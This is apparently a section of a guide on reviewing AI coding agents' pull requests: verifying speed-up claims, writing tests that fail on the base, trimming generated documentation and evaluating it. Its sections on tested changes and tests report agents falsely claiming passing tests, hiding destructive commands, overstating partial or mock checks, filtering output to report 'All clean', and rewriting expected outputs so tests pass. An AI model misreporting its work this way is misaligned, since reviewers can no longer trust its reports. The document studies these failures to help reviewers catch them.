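The result often depended on the workload. Eight fixes were slower than the base at one of the three sizes. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a step-by-step search through a map's keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the PR's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys.

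The binary search also missed a key when the keys had been added in descending order, and the project had to repair it later. The researchers found this by generating tests for the changed lines and comparing the outputs of the base and head. Outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. The difference was intended or harmless in ten of these, but the other 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention and their tests didn't cover.

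Some of these changes could do real damage. A permission library could refuse access that a parent role had granted. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in when more than 1,024 clients were active. Another project's code failed when someone registered a 32nd type of component.

"Delivered" refers only to speed, so a fix can be one of the 18 successes and still contain unmentioned changes. At least two of the 18 do, because 14 fixes had unmentioned changes and only 12 failed to deliver. Between 4 and 16 of the 30 merged fixes were therefore both as fast as promised and free of unmentioned changes.

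### How far these results go

It would be wrong to conclude that maintainers merge the fixes that work because 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered and only 6 of 23 rejected ones held. The two groups had different rules, as these invented results show:

| Claim | Measured speed-up | Under the rule for rejected fixes | Under the rule for merged fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.6 (interval 1.5 to 1.7) | Held | Fell short |
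| Faster, no number | 1.1 (clear gain) | Partly held | Delivered |

All 23 rejected fixes came with a measurement, and 16 of them included a claim of a specific number. Most of the merged fixes were only claimed to be faster, which is easier to achieve than a specific number.

The samples are also small. Even if the 23 rejected fixes were a random sample, the true share of claims that hold could be between about 13% and 46%. The researchers picked merged fixes that were practical to test, which favoured small, self-contained changes. Small gains disappear easily in such code, so nine failures in 30 may overstate the problem.

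For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the PR didn't provide a workload, so the Claude agent had to make up its own. A workload that rarely runs the slow code could make a good fix look useless. These results show that false performance claims are easy to find and illustrate how they go wrong, but they don't provide a reliable failure rate for agents in general. All the fixes also date from October 2025 or earlier.

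### How to measure a claimed speed-up

An operator can apply most of the same method before opening a PR:

1. Build the base and the head separately, on the same machine and with the same settings.
2. Choose a job that someone actually needs to run, and use identical input for both versions.
3. Run it at several sizes, including a small one and the size in the claim.
4. Alternate between the versions and repeat the runs.
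5. Report the typical speed-up at each size with an interval.
6. Check that both versions give the same output, including for unusual input.

Alternating matters because a computer's speed changes while the test is running. Suppose each run takes 1 millisecond longer than the one before, whichever version is running. The order base, base, head, head then adds 1 millisecond to the base's total and 5 to the head's. Qi and colleagues used the order base, head, head, base, which adds 3 milliseconds to each and keeps the comparison fair.

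They calculated the interval by bootstrapping. A program picks timings at random from each version's results, allowing repeats, and calculates the speed-up from that selection. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the speed-ups. If the range includes 1, the test hasn't shown that the fix changes the speed.

Suppose an agent says it has made tally, the invented program from earlier sections, three times as fast. The measurements might look like this:

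| Rows in the file | Base | Head | Speed-up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 ms | 2.2 ms | 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 21 ms | 14 ms | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,100 ms | 700 ms | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

The claim is true for a million rows, but the change makes tally slightly slower on small files. If most people use tally on files with 100 rows, the maintainer may not want the change. The PR should include the table and the script that produced it, so a reviewer can repeat the test.

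Running the change doesn't have to take long. The simpler method that Qi and colleagues used for rejected fixes took at most 30 minutes per fix. It would miss small gains, but it exposed a fix that ran 80 times slower.

### Tests that pass without the fix

A test for a bug fix should fail on the base and pass on the head. If it passes on both, it doesn't show whether the fix works, because it passes even with the bug present. It can still show that the change hasn't broken something else.

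The bug in tally was that it left out the last row of a file with no final newline. An agent might add either of these tests:

```
def test_sums_all_rows():
    assert tally_sum("amount\n10\n20\n") == 30

def test_no_final_newline():
    assert tally_sum("amount\n10\n20") == 30
```

The first test has a newline after the 20, so the old code also returns 30 and the test passes on both versions. The old code returns 10 for the second test's input, so that test fails on the base and passes on the head.

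To check this, the operator copies the new test file into the base without the fix and runs it there. These commands do so for a branch called `fix-last-row`:

```
git worktree add --detach ../base $(git merge-base main fix-last-row)
git worktree add --detach ../head fix-last-row
cp ../head/tests/test_reader.py ../base/tests/

(cd ../base && pytest tests/test_reader.py)
(cd ../head && pytest tests/test_reader.py)
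```

Performance tests can have the same problem. In a PR for rsbuild, Copilot added a test that requires a function to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code already took about 41 microseconds, so the function could become more than 2,000 times slower without failing the test. For 28 of the 30 merged fixes, the PR's tests ran on the old code, and in 17 of those cases they passed. Only two fixes had tests that failed because the old code was too slow. In four cases, the PR's tests failed on the merged code.

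Agents also rely on such tests while they work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, reran checks that an OpenAI model had chosen while fixing 110 known bugs. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original buggy code. In 23.8% of the runs where the agent received no feedback on its checks, it submitted a fix backed only by checks that also passed on the buggy code.

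The researchers then tried telling the agent whether each passing check also passed on the buggy code. This reduced the share to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent got only a general reminder to think about what its checks covered. The agent's evidence improved, but it didn't fix noticeably more bugs. In a smaller trial with another model, the reminder alone helped, and the extra information added no detectable benefit.

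An operator can also put the requirement in the agent's instructions. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent that writes tests for a pull request. The prompt requires every test to fail on the commit before the change and pass on the change. It also tells the agent to run the tests in a real terminal and not to invent output.

The test also has to fail for the right reason. In a PR for GitButler, a program for managing code changes, Copilot added a class that caches a user's name and email. The PR's test gets the name from the class twice and checks that only one real request was made. On the base branch, this test would fail because the class doesn't exist. The test also never displays a list of branches, which was the slow operation, so it can't show that displaying the list takes fewer requests.

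A test can fail on the base for a good reason and still reject a correct fix. Xu and Wu found 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's fix, but 27% of them also failed on the fix the project's developers had written. Those checks were testing details of the agent's solution. A better test checks something a user can observe, such as the total that tally prints.

Test coverage, the share of code that runs during the tests, can't settle the question either. The first tally test above runs the function that reads the file but would miss the bug. Agents' new tests often don't even increase coverage. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 agentic PRs from AIDev. Among those that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage in 35.9% of the Java PRs and 22.5% of the Python PRs.

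### When an agent says it has tested the change

An agent may say that tests passed when it never ran any, though this seems to be uncommon in recent agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of the commands they had run, using 18 runs for each of 14 agent setups. It counted runs in which the agent falsely claimed passing tests, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. This happened in five of Gemini CLI's runs and two of Claude Code's, and most setups had no such runs. The count combines all three problems, so false claims about tests may be rarer than these figures. Eighteen runs per setup are also too few to measure a rare failure well.

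More often, an agent runs a real test but claims more than the result supports. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 21, the agent had misreported the result of a check. In 56, it had treated a limited check or a partial step as proof that the whole thing worked.

One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would normally use it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user tried it with the real program. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real but came from an older version, and the new one hadn't started.

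An agent can also miss a problem by filtering a tool's output. One agent ran Biome, a code checker, and viewed only the output lines containing "Checked". It then announced "All clean", although Biome can print a "Checked" line alongside errors. A later check found a formatting mistake.

These cases came to light because users objected, so they don't show how often each mistake happens. They do suggest that when an agent reports "all tests pass", the operator should ask for the exact command, the commit it ran on and the full output. A link to the CI run provides most of this, as long as the run is for the PR's latest commit. The reviewer still has to judge whether those tests cover what the description claims.

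Correcting a false claim also takes time. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, the user typically had to send three more messages, and the agent worked for a median of 5.6 more minutes.

### Cutting a change from 1,200 lines to 191

More tests don't necessarily make a change easier to verify. DataFusion's maintainer, Andrew Lamb, says he hasn't seen a PR with too few tests in six months. In *Transcript Testing* (2026), he describes agents writing hundreds of lines of tests that are so hard to read that he suspects reviewers often skim or skip them, and he admits to skipping some himself.

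In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) gives the example of a PR that changed how DataFusion uses Bloom filters, which are small summaries that let a program rule out blocks of data without reading them. The first version had more than 1,200 lines of changes and included four test functions with about 400 lines in total. The tests covered the new code thoroughly, and Lamb's own agent approved them.

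Lamb wanted to know what DataFusion read from the file before and after the change. The tests checked internal counters, such as how many blocks the program had ruled out, so he had to infer the reads from them. Most of the test code only set up data.

Lamb and a contributor replaced this approach with what he calls transcript tests. Each test runs a query and records in plain words each part of the file that the program reads, such as the footer or a page from a particular column. It then compares this record with a stored expected transcript. A reviewer can see which reads a change adds or removes without interpreting the counters.

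Lamb and the other maintainers merged a 191-line version, which resolved the question that 400 lines of passing tests had not. It may be shorter partly because the code that produces transcripts moved to a separate PR, and one example can't show how much review time the method saves.

A transcript is only useful if someone reads it, because an agent can easily replace the expected text with whatever the new code produces. Qi and colleagues found Codex doing something similar in mochi, a programming language project. To make programs faster, Codex changed the instructions that the language runs on, and its only test change was to update the names of those instructions in six files of expected output. The tests showed that the new instructions were there, but none measured whether programs ran faster.

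## Deciding what documentation an agent should add

A change that works may leave a project's documentation out of date, or it may need no documentation at all. Agents often write documentation even when none is needed. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) found that 41.5% of 33,097 agentic PRs in AIDev changed at least one documentation file. Merging an unnecessary page breaks nothing, but maintainers then have to keep it correct for as long as it stays in the repository.

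### Files that nobody requested

In October 2025, Cursor users complained on its forum that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept leaving Markdown files in their projects. In the thread *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, one user reported five new files after a single request. In a later thread, *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, a user listed five unwanted files that Sonnet 4.5 wrote after changing a notification system: a summary, implementation details, flowcharts, a template reference and a deployment guide. Another user had to stop Haiku 4.5 by hand because it kept producing files with names like FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md.

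*How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files*, a post from December 2025, describes the same problem with agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which left files like TEST_RESULTS.md and IMPLEMENTATION_PLAN.md in a repository's main folder.

Complaints can't show how often this happened, since people who have no trouble rarely start a thread. One user hadn't seen it with Opus 4.1 or 4.5, so it may have been worst in a few models. It is also unclear whether newer agents still do it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark from October 2026, flags a run if the agent leaves a new file that nobody requested, so researchers still consider the problem worth measuring, but it counts files of every kind, not only documentation.

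There is better evidence that newer models edit documentation unnecessarily. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a code change or a reported documentation gap and had each agent decide whether to edit anything. In the main test, 82 cases needed an edit and 35 did not.

| Agent's model | Left the documentation alone when it should (of 35) | Made an edit when one was needed (of 82) |
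|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 21 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 27 | 66 |
| GLM 5.2 | 29 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 65 |

GPT-5.5 made 25 unnecessary edits and missed three necessary ones, while Opus 4.8 made five and missed 17. Some of the 35 cases may be mislabelled, because the researchers sometimes concluded that a change needed no documentation just because the project hadn't written any within 90 days.

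Unnecessary edits often began when an agent found an internal name that sounded like a feature for users, or a page that mentioned the component it had changed. Once it decided to edit, it looked for somewhere to put the text and didn't reconsider, even when it found evidence that no edit was needed.

### The same fact in several files

Projects used to have a README (an introduction to the project) and perhaps a developer guide. Many now also have AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and other files for particular tools. In a position paper from IBM, Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) call the spread of these files "Markdown Mayhem". They argue that when many agents keep updating many files, the files repeat and contradict each other until nobody can tell which version is authoritative, but they don't measure how often this happens. They propose that projects set rules for managing these files.

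A simple calculation shows how copies can come to disagree. Suppose five files in the repository of tally, the invented program from earlier sections, give the command for running its tests, and someone moves the tests. If an agent updates each copy correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all five are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

There is therefore about a 41% chance that at least one file has the wrong command. Someone who opens one of the five at random still has a 90% chance of finding the right command, the same as if there were only one copy. But two people may find different commands, and someone who sees both can't tell which is current. If the tests move again, the chance that the agent updates every copy correctly both times is about 35%.

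Real mistakes are probably not independent. An agent that searches for the old command will find every exact copy but may miss every copy worded differently. If the agent always got all five copies right or all five wrong, the chance of five correct copies would rise to 0.9.

Liu and colleagues audited 1,267 documentation patches for DoGBench and found that in 13.3%, agents updated one page but left another on the same subject out of date. In 30.1%, the agent stopped searching after finding the first page that seemed suitable.

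### Comments that narrate the code

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses the category "excessive documentation" for comments that the project's own fix doesn't have, such as those that explain obvious code or describe what changed instead of why. An agent might add two such comments to the fix for tally's missing last row:

```
# Check whether there is any leftover text
if leftover:
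    # Return the leftover text (previously this was skipped)
    yield leftover
```

The first comment repeats the line below it. The second describes old code that a later reader can't see. A person who knew why the fix was needed could replace both:

```
# Some bank exports have no newline after the last row.
if leftover:
    yield leftover
```

Agents differ in how much they comment. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that comments made up 7.6% of the added code in Claude Code's median diff, 6.5% in Copilot's and 4.2% in Cursor's. The median diffs from Codex, Devin and people contained no comments. These figures don't show how many of the comments were useful.

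Lamb describes a DataFusion PR with what he calls "wall-of-text obfuscation comments". Over a few rounds of review, he asked the author to read the comments and rewrite them in their own words. After those rounds, the PR added 1,164 lines instead of 1,526, a 24% reduction. Some of the 362-line difference may have been code, since the count covers the whole PR. The author could have saved Lamb those rounds by reading the comments before submitting them.

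### Plans and notes that outlive the work

Agents often write a plan before a task and notes while they work. Gao and Chen also examined 557 coding sessions and found that 25.1% of agents' interactions with documentation involved these plans and notes. That share is provisional because a language model classified many of the files and nobody checked its labels.

A plan can mislead an agent after the task is done, because its list of remaining work may include items finished months ago, and the agent has no easy way to know this. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports 85 plan files from a search of 36,710 repositories. Nobody had revised 78 of them after the first commit.

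The search suggests that few projects keep plans, since the 85 it found came from only ten repositories, 66 of them from one. But it covered only the folders that particular tools use for plans, so it would have missed any in a repository's main folder, where the December 2025 post describes them. An unrevised plan may also be harmless if readers can see that it is an old record.

A plan can also cause trouble while it is still current. In *Your Claude Wrote a Spec. My Claude TLDR'd It*, a developer describes asking Claude to plan a support tool that issued credit card refunds. Page 12 of the 20-page plan contained a format for the refund records that Claude had made up. The developer had skimmed the plan, and nobody else questioned the format. The team's test refunds then produced broken data that other people had to clean up.

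### Context files that grow or go stale

In *tiered context architecture* (2026), a user reported in March 2026 that 18 of more than 60 projects had context files longer than 500 lines. These files grew with no regular process for removing text.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found the same pattern. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. People rarely deleted instructions individually. About two thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file. The files then grew faster than before, by 4.8% per commit instead of 2.8%.

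Chakrabarti argues that adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one feels risky when nobody remembers why it is there. Only 0.9% of the instructions came with a recorded reason. In an experiment where models maintained a set of instructions without recording reasons, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference set, and the more capable Opus 5 ended up with 6.7 times as many. Better models may make this problem worse.

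Other context files have the opposite problem, because nobody updates them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. Files in active projects also fall behind. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React toolkit, one of its instruction files listed version 18 for another 13 days.

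In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (June 2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues used 14 articles of advice to draw up a list of six "configuration smells", or signs of a badly maintained context file. They found at least one smell in the context files of 91 out of 100 popular projects. A language model flagged four of the smells, and a researcher checked each case by hand. The other two depend only on the file's length or number of commits.

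| Smell | What the file contains | Flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | Style rules that automatic checkers already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context Bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | – |
| Skill Leakage | Detailed instructions that few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | Rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init Fossilization | Text that nobody has changed since the first commit | 24 | – |
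| Blind Reference | A link without an explanation of its purpose | 16 | 14 |

Unlike the IBM paper, this one includes measurements, but they only show how often projects depart from common advice. The researchers didn't run agents to see whether the smells do any harm. Some smells clearly could. For example, the context file of inkline, an interface toolkit, gives two different folders for new components, and an agent can't follow both instructions.

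In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) ran agents with three real outdated instructions, including a test command in the AGENTS.md file of pyflow, a code-analysis project. The project's maintainers had moved the tests in July 2026 without changing the command. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, but the check usually reported success anyway because of how the agent had filtered the output.

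Sonnet recovered, but it used about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command. The agents fixed nearly every bug, so measuring only the success rate would have missed these extra calls. None of them corrected the file, so the next agent had the same problem. Deleting the command didn't save Sonnet any calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. The other two instructions caused no measurable extra work.

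### The case for writing more

Agents also read documentation, and some people argue that this calls for more of it. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) points out that users increasingly rely on agents that treat outdated product documentation as authoritative, and proposes having agents maintain that documentation. Over 43 days, the paper's system of agents went through 499 support tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation. People reviewed the system's updates.

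Thin documentation also causes problems. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) reports that scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility, noticed that an agent missed details of a software library when the library's documentation was incomplete or superficial. The facility's data analysts are moving towards worked examples for particular instruments and experiments.

On the forum, some Cursor users defended Claude's long files because the files let it resume a project weeks later. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* also recommends detailed plans for long tasks, written for a reader who has only the repository and the plan. Agents do reopen such notes. In the sessions that Gao and Chen studied, agents consulted working notes 382 times and wrote or edited them 367 times.

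These are good reasons to explain tasks fully and keep the explanation current, but they don't justify keeping every file an agent writes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that documentation could help or hinder agents depending on how it was organised. The pages for the business software ERPNext explain how to do specific tasks, which suited the agents. ServiceNow's reference pages list everything its interface can do without indicating what to use for common tasks, and could mislead them. Extra documentation probably helps most in projects that have little of it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that generated context files mostly repeated existing documentation, but consistently helped when the researchers removed the other documentation.

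Text kept only because an agent might need it can grow without limit. *Who is scientific code for?* (2026) describes a scientist who doesn't read the comments that agents leave in his analysis script. He keeps them as context for future agents, and the script keeps growing.

### Choosing where information should go

An agent should **write nothing** if the change makes no difference to anyone who uses or works on the project. Faster internal code, a renamed private function or a new test usually needs no documentation, and neither does a style rule that a tool already enforces. Leaving it out saves maintainers from reviewing, updating and perhaps translating it. The risk is that the agent leaves out documentation that is needed. Some agents in DoGBench searched for a feature's documentation, found none and concluded that the maintainers didn't want any.

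The agent should **edit an existing page** if part of it is no longer true or complete. For example, if tally's manual includes a warning that every file must end with a newline, the fix makes that warning wrong, and the agent should delete it. Editing keeps the fact where readers already look for it. The agent should also search the whole repository, including context files and comments, for the old name, value or behaviour.

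A link with a few words on what it leads to can often replace a second copy. But Gao and Chen never saw an agent follow a link from one document to another, so a test command may be worth repeating in AGENTS.md even if the contributor guide already has it. A project that does this should note where the other copy is.

An agent should add a page when readers have a new task that no existing page covers. Someone using a new import feature, for example, may need to know what to install, which steps to follow and how to recover from an error. The page needs a link from somewhere these readers already go. It also needs a named person who agrees to keep it correct, because the contributor whose agent wrote it may never come back. If nobody agrees to maintain it, the project may be better off without the page.

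**A note belongs in the PR** if it explains how the work was done. Plans, test results and rejected approaches help the reviewer, and nobody expects a closed PR to describe the current code. A folded section can hold them without making the description longer to read. But people who later read only the files may never see the note. If someone who doesn't know the reason for a fix could undo it by mistake, the reason belongs in a comment beside the code.

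An agent may still need a plan file during a long task. It can delete the file before opening the PR or keep it outside the project, as Claude Code's plan mode does, according to Ronacher (2025).

### Telling agents to write fewer files

The usual advice on the Cursor forum was to add a rule against summary files and tell the agent to give a short summary in the chat instead. Results in late 2025 were mixed. One user already had such a rule when Sonnet 4.5 created five Markdown files. Another banned Markdown files and got text files with similar content. A third found that the agent still wrote the file and then deleted it, which used the same time and tokens. One user said that two rules solved the problem, one banning all documentation, changelog and summary files and the other banning the agent from summarising its changes at all.

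The December 2025 post calls the problem "100% solvable". It proposes adding a line to AGENTS.md that tells agents to read a separate guide before creating documentation. The guide has them put most new files in a docs folder, with a date in the filename and the author's name in the text. This makes old files easier to recognise and trace, but it may not reduce the number of files, and the post gives no measurements.

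The developer whose team used the invented refund format now sets limits before Claude writes a plan. These include a maximum of three paragraphs, a list of topics to leave out, and an instruction to ask about anything the team hasn't decided. The developer also reads the whole plan before sending it to anyone, which would have caught the refund format even if Claude had ignored the limits.

Each new rule also makes the context file longer, and may stay there after the model that needed it is gone. Chakrabarti tested a remedy in which the model that maintains the instructions records why it added each one. After 51 rounds, these sets were only 1.4% larger than necessary, compared with 211.3% without the reasons. The tasks were artificial, with requirements such as using a certain word exactly five times, so the effect in real projects may be smaller. Recording a reason costs little, though:

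```
Do not create summary or report files. Summarise the work in chat.
<!-- Added October 2025 because Sonnet 4.5 left five report files
after one request. Try removing this rule with newer models. -->
```

Operators don't have to rely on the agent following the rule. This command lists every Markdown or text file that the tally fix would add to the project:

```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=A main...fix-last-row -- '*.md' '*.txt'
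```

If the list contains a file that nobody requested, the operator can delete it, move anything useful to an existing page or the PR, or find someone to maintain it.

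## Testing whether generated documentation is accurate and useful

Even when an agent puts documentation in the right place, someone still has to check whether it is accurate and useful, because CI does little of this. Suppose the manual for tally, the invented program from earlier sections, says that tally skips blank rows when it actually stops at them. Every test would still pass, because the tests check the code, not the manual. Some projects also run the examples in their documentation, which catches a broken command but not a false sentence beside it.

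Such mistakes are common. *DocPrism* (2025), which presents a tool for finding them, reports errors in at least 11% of code-documentation pairs across four programming languages. Agents may also rely on a false statement before running anything. Gao and Chen found that agents consulted documentation on their own initiative in 70.2% of cases and in response to a failure in only 7.5%.

### Scoring by a language model

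The easiest method is to have a language model grade the text against a list of criteria. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, had a model extract quality criteria from international documentation standards and GitHub's style guide. They then removed duplicates and fixed the wording, which left 14 criteria from the standards, such as correctness and completeness, and 12 from GitHub, such as readability and ease of navigation. A model scores the description of each function or class from 1 to 5 on every criterion, and the final score is the average.

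The model's scores agreed fairly well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means both ranked the texts in the same order). Averaging can hide a serious fault, though. A description that scores 1 for correctness and 5 on the other 13 criteria still averages 4.71.

Han and colleagues also built a documentation generator, CodeDoc, which scored 11.6 to 17.0% higher than an earlier one called RepoAgent. But CodeDoc writes from the same criteria the judge uses, and revises its text once in response to the judge's comments. Its higher score may partly result from this tailoring to the judge.

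A scoring formula can also reward length directly. Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, had eight models document a medical physics library and four models judge the results. They multiplied each score by a factor that depends on the average length of a section:

| Average words per section | Factor |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.7 |
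| 50 to 99 | 0.8 |
| 100 to 199 | 1.2 |
| 200 to 299 | 1.0 |
| 300 or more | 0.9 |

Suppose the judges' marks come to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 95 words per section, the final score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 2.92 on the paper's five-point scale. Adding ten words per section raises the score to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, or 3.88, even if those words contain no useful information.

The judges came from the same four model families as the models that wrote the documentation, and the two Gemini models ranked highest. Their documentation may well have been the best, but a judge might also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Recalculating the ranking without the scores each model received from the judge in its own family would help distinguish these explanations.

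AI judges don't always favour longer documents or models from their own developer. In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna graded design documents for 1,000 projects. Google's Gemma wrote the shortest documents and scored highest, at 3.48 out of 5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about twice as much and scored lowest, at 2.84. Conciseness was one of the seven criteria, but Gemma would still lead without it, by about 3.43 to 2.90.

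A more basic problem is that a judge may not know what the documentation should contain. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that gave full marks to two sets of documentation for the code checker pylint. When a model was then asked to fill in four missing details about one feature, it got all four right with one set and none with the other, which contained only generic descriptions.

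A team can test the judge it uses to grade documentation by having it regrade a good page twice, once with filler added and once with a true statement changed to a false one. If the filler raises the score or the false statement barely lowers it, the team shouldn't use that judge to choose between pages.

### Tracing statements to the code

The claim-by-claim check for PR descriptions also works for documentation, except that the checker compares each statement with the current code instead of a diff.

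Automating this is hard. When *DocPrism* simply asked a language model to find inconsistencies, the model flagged more than 90% of functions. One major reason was that it treated ordinary omissions as faults, although documentation is supposed to leave out some of what the code does. If 11 of every 100 functions really had errors, at least 79 of the 90 flags would be false alarms. *DocPrism* therefore has the model sort its findings into categories, and a separate program keeps only those where the documentation is wrong.

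Agents can also compare documents with each other to find contradictions, although documents that agree can still be wrong. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, built an agent that breaks each new document into single claims and compares them with its earlier documents on related code. If it finds too many contradictions, it looks up more information or rewrites the draft. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, found contradictions in an average of 13% of related document pairs from existing systems. The new agent reduced this inconsistency by 75.5%.

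Marking uncertainty can help people decide which statements to check first. *Reversa* (de Macedo and da Costa, 2026) proposes a framework that separates confirmed claims from inferred ones and lists gaps for a person to fill. The researchers tried it while moving a cash-machine program from COBOL, an old business language, to Go. The agents produced 517 claims with confidence ratings and recorded ten gaps. The researchers hadn't finished comparing the new program's behaviour with the old one's, so the trial can't show whether the ratings were right.

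Tracing finds false statements more easily than omissions. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), models explained how passages of documentation related to code. Among the faulty explanations, 39.3% missed key details and another 30.0% were otherwise incomplete, while only 6.3% misinterpreted the code. For example, an explanation that `fetchData()` "retrieves results" is true but omits that the results come in pages. It would pass a line-by-line check, but a reader who relied on it could retrieve only the first page.

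### Asking questions with and without the documentation

Asking questions about a project can reveal what its documentation leaves out. Wang and colleagues built SWD-Bench from 4,170 PRs that added features to 12 popular Python projects. A model described each feature, and the researchers turned each description into three tasks: deciding whether a given version of the project has the feature, naming the files that implement it, and filling in details removed from the description. The correct answers came from the PRs, so no judge had to decide whether the documentation seemed helpful.

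GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then worked through 480 of these entries, using passages retrieved from different kinds of documentation. The table averages scores over both models and three amounts of retrieved text. Guessing would score 50% on the first task.

| Documentation | Feature present or absent | Finding the files | Filling in details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 30.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepWiki, summaries of modules | 54.1% | 47.8% | 24.4% |
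| Written by the projects' developers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.2% |
| RepoAgent, descriptions of functions and classes | 64.9% | 68.3% | 28.1% |

The row without documentation is important because the models already knew something about these well-known projects. Without any documentation, they scored 30.3% for finding files, which makes DeepWiki's 47.8% less impressive. Even the best documentation supplied little more than a quarter of the missing details.

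Wang and colleagues also gave RepoAgent's documentation to SWE-agent, an agent that fixes reported bugs. It solved 30 of 57 issues instead of 25, which they report as a 20% improvement. A gain of five issues is weak evidence that the documentation helped. Even if SWE-agent still solved all 25 of the original issues, chance alone would produce a difference this one-sided, in either direction, about one time in sixteen.

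A team can also test documentation by having people answer questions with it, but their experience affects the result. In *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024), generated documentation helped inexperienced developers understand unfamiliar functions, but the effect on professionals was mixed. A team that tests a beginner's guide on its senior engineers could therefore misjudge how useful it is to beginners.

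This method only tests what the questions cover, so it doesn't replace tracing. A page can give readers every answer they need and still contain a false statement that nobody asked about.

### Rebuilding software from its documentation

A stricter test is to remove the code and have a model rewrite it from the documentation. If the new code passes the original code's tests, the documentation must have contained most of what the model needed. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) calls documentation equivalent to its code if it describes the code accurately and completely. The paper's tool achieved this equivalence for 53.4% of the functions it tried.

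Whole files are harder to rebuild from a description. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) had one model describe 11 files from SymPy, a mathematics library, and another rebuild each file from its description. The second model also received the surrounding package and a list of the names that the file had to provide. On average, the rebuilt files passed 32% of the tests. One file passed all of them every time, and four never passed any.

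A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the description was useless. In the larger files, a single syntax error or wrong import could stop every test from running, and that mistake may come from the model rebuilding the file rather than from the description.

Files with more description per line of code did better, but this is weak evidence for writing more, because short files tend to get more description per line and are also easier to rebuild. In a separate experiment, Arman and Molybog kept the facts the same and changed only the length. A model recovered all five required settings from both a 38-word description and a 664-word one. When they removed facts instead, the model recovered only the facts that remained.

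In *The Code of Theseus*, an agent rebuilt 29 whole Python libraries. In every run, it had a statement of the library's purpose, a list of the names the tests needed, and 30% of the tests. In half of the runs, it also had requirements and an architecture document that a model had written from the original code. These lengthened its prompt from about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 4,800.

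The extra documents made little difference to whether the software worked. The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without them and 35.8% with them, a gap that chance could easily explain. But with the documents, the agent organised the code more like the original library. A score for how closely the modules matched rose from 0.54 to 0.63 (p = 0.005), excluding modules that the agent had to create anyway. These results may understate how much the documents can help, because 69% of the runs reached their limit of 1,000 steps and a stronger agent might have got further. Sas and colleagues conclude that such documents can convey design information that tests don't capture.

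Rebuilding the code from its documentation is a suitable test for specifications and detailed reference pages. It is a poor test for beginner's guides, because a good one deliberately leaves out most of the implementation and would fail. A page that simply copied the source code would also pass.

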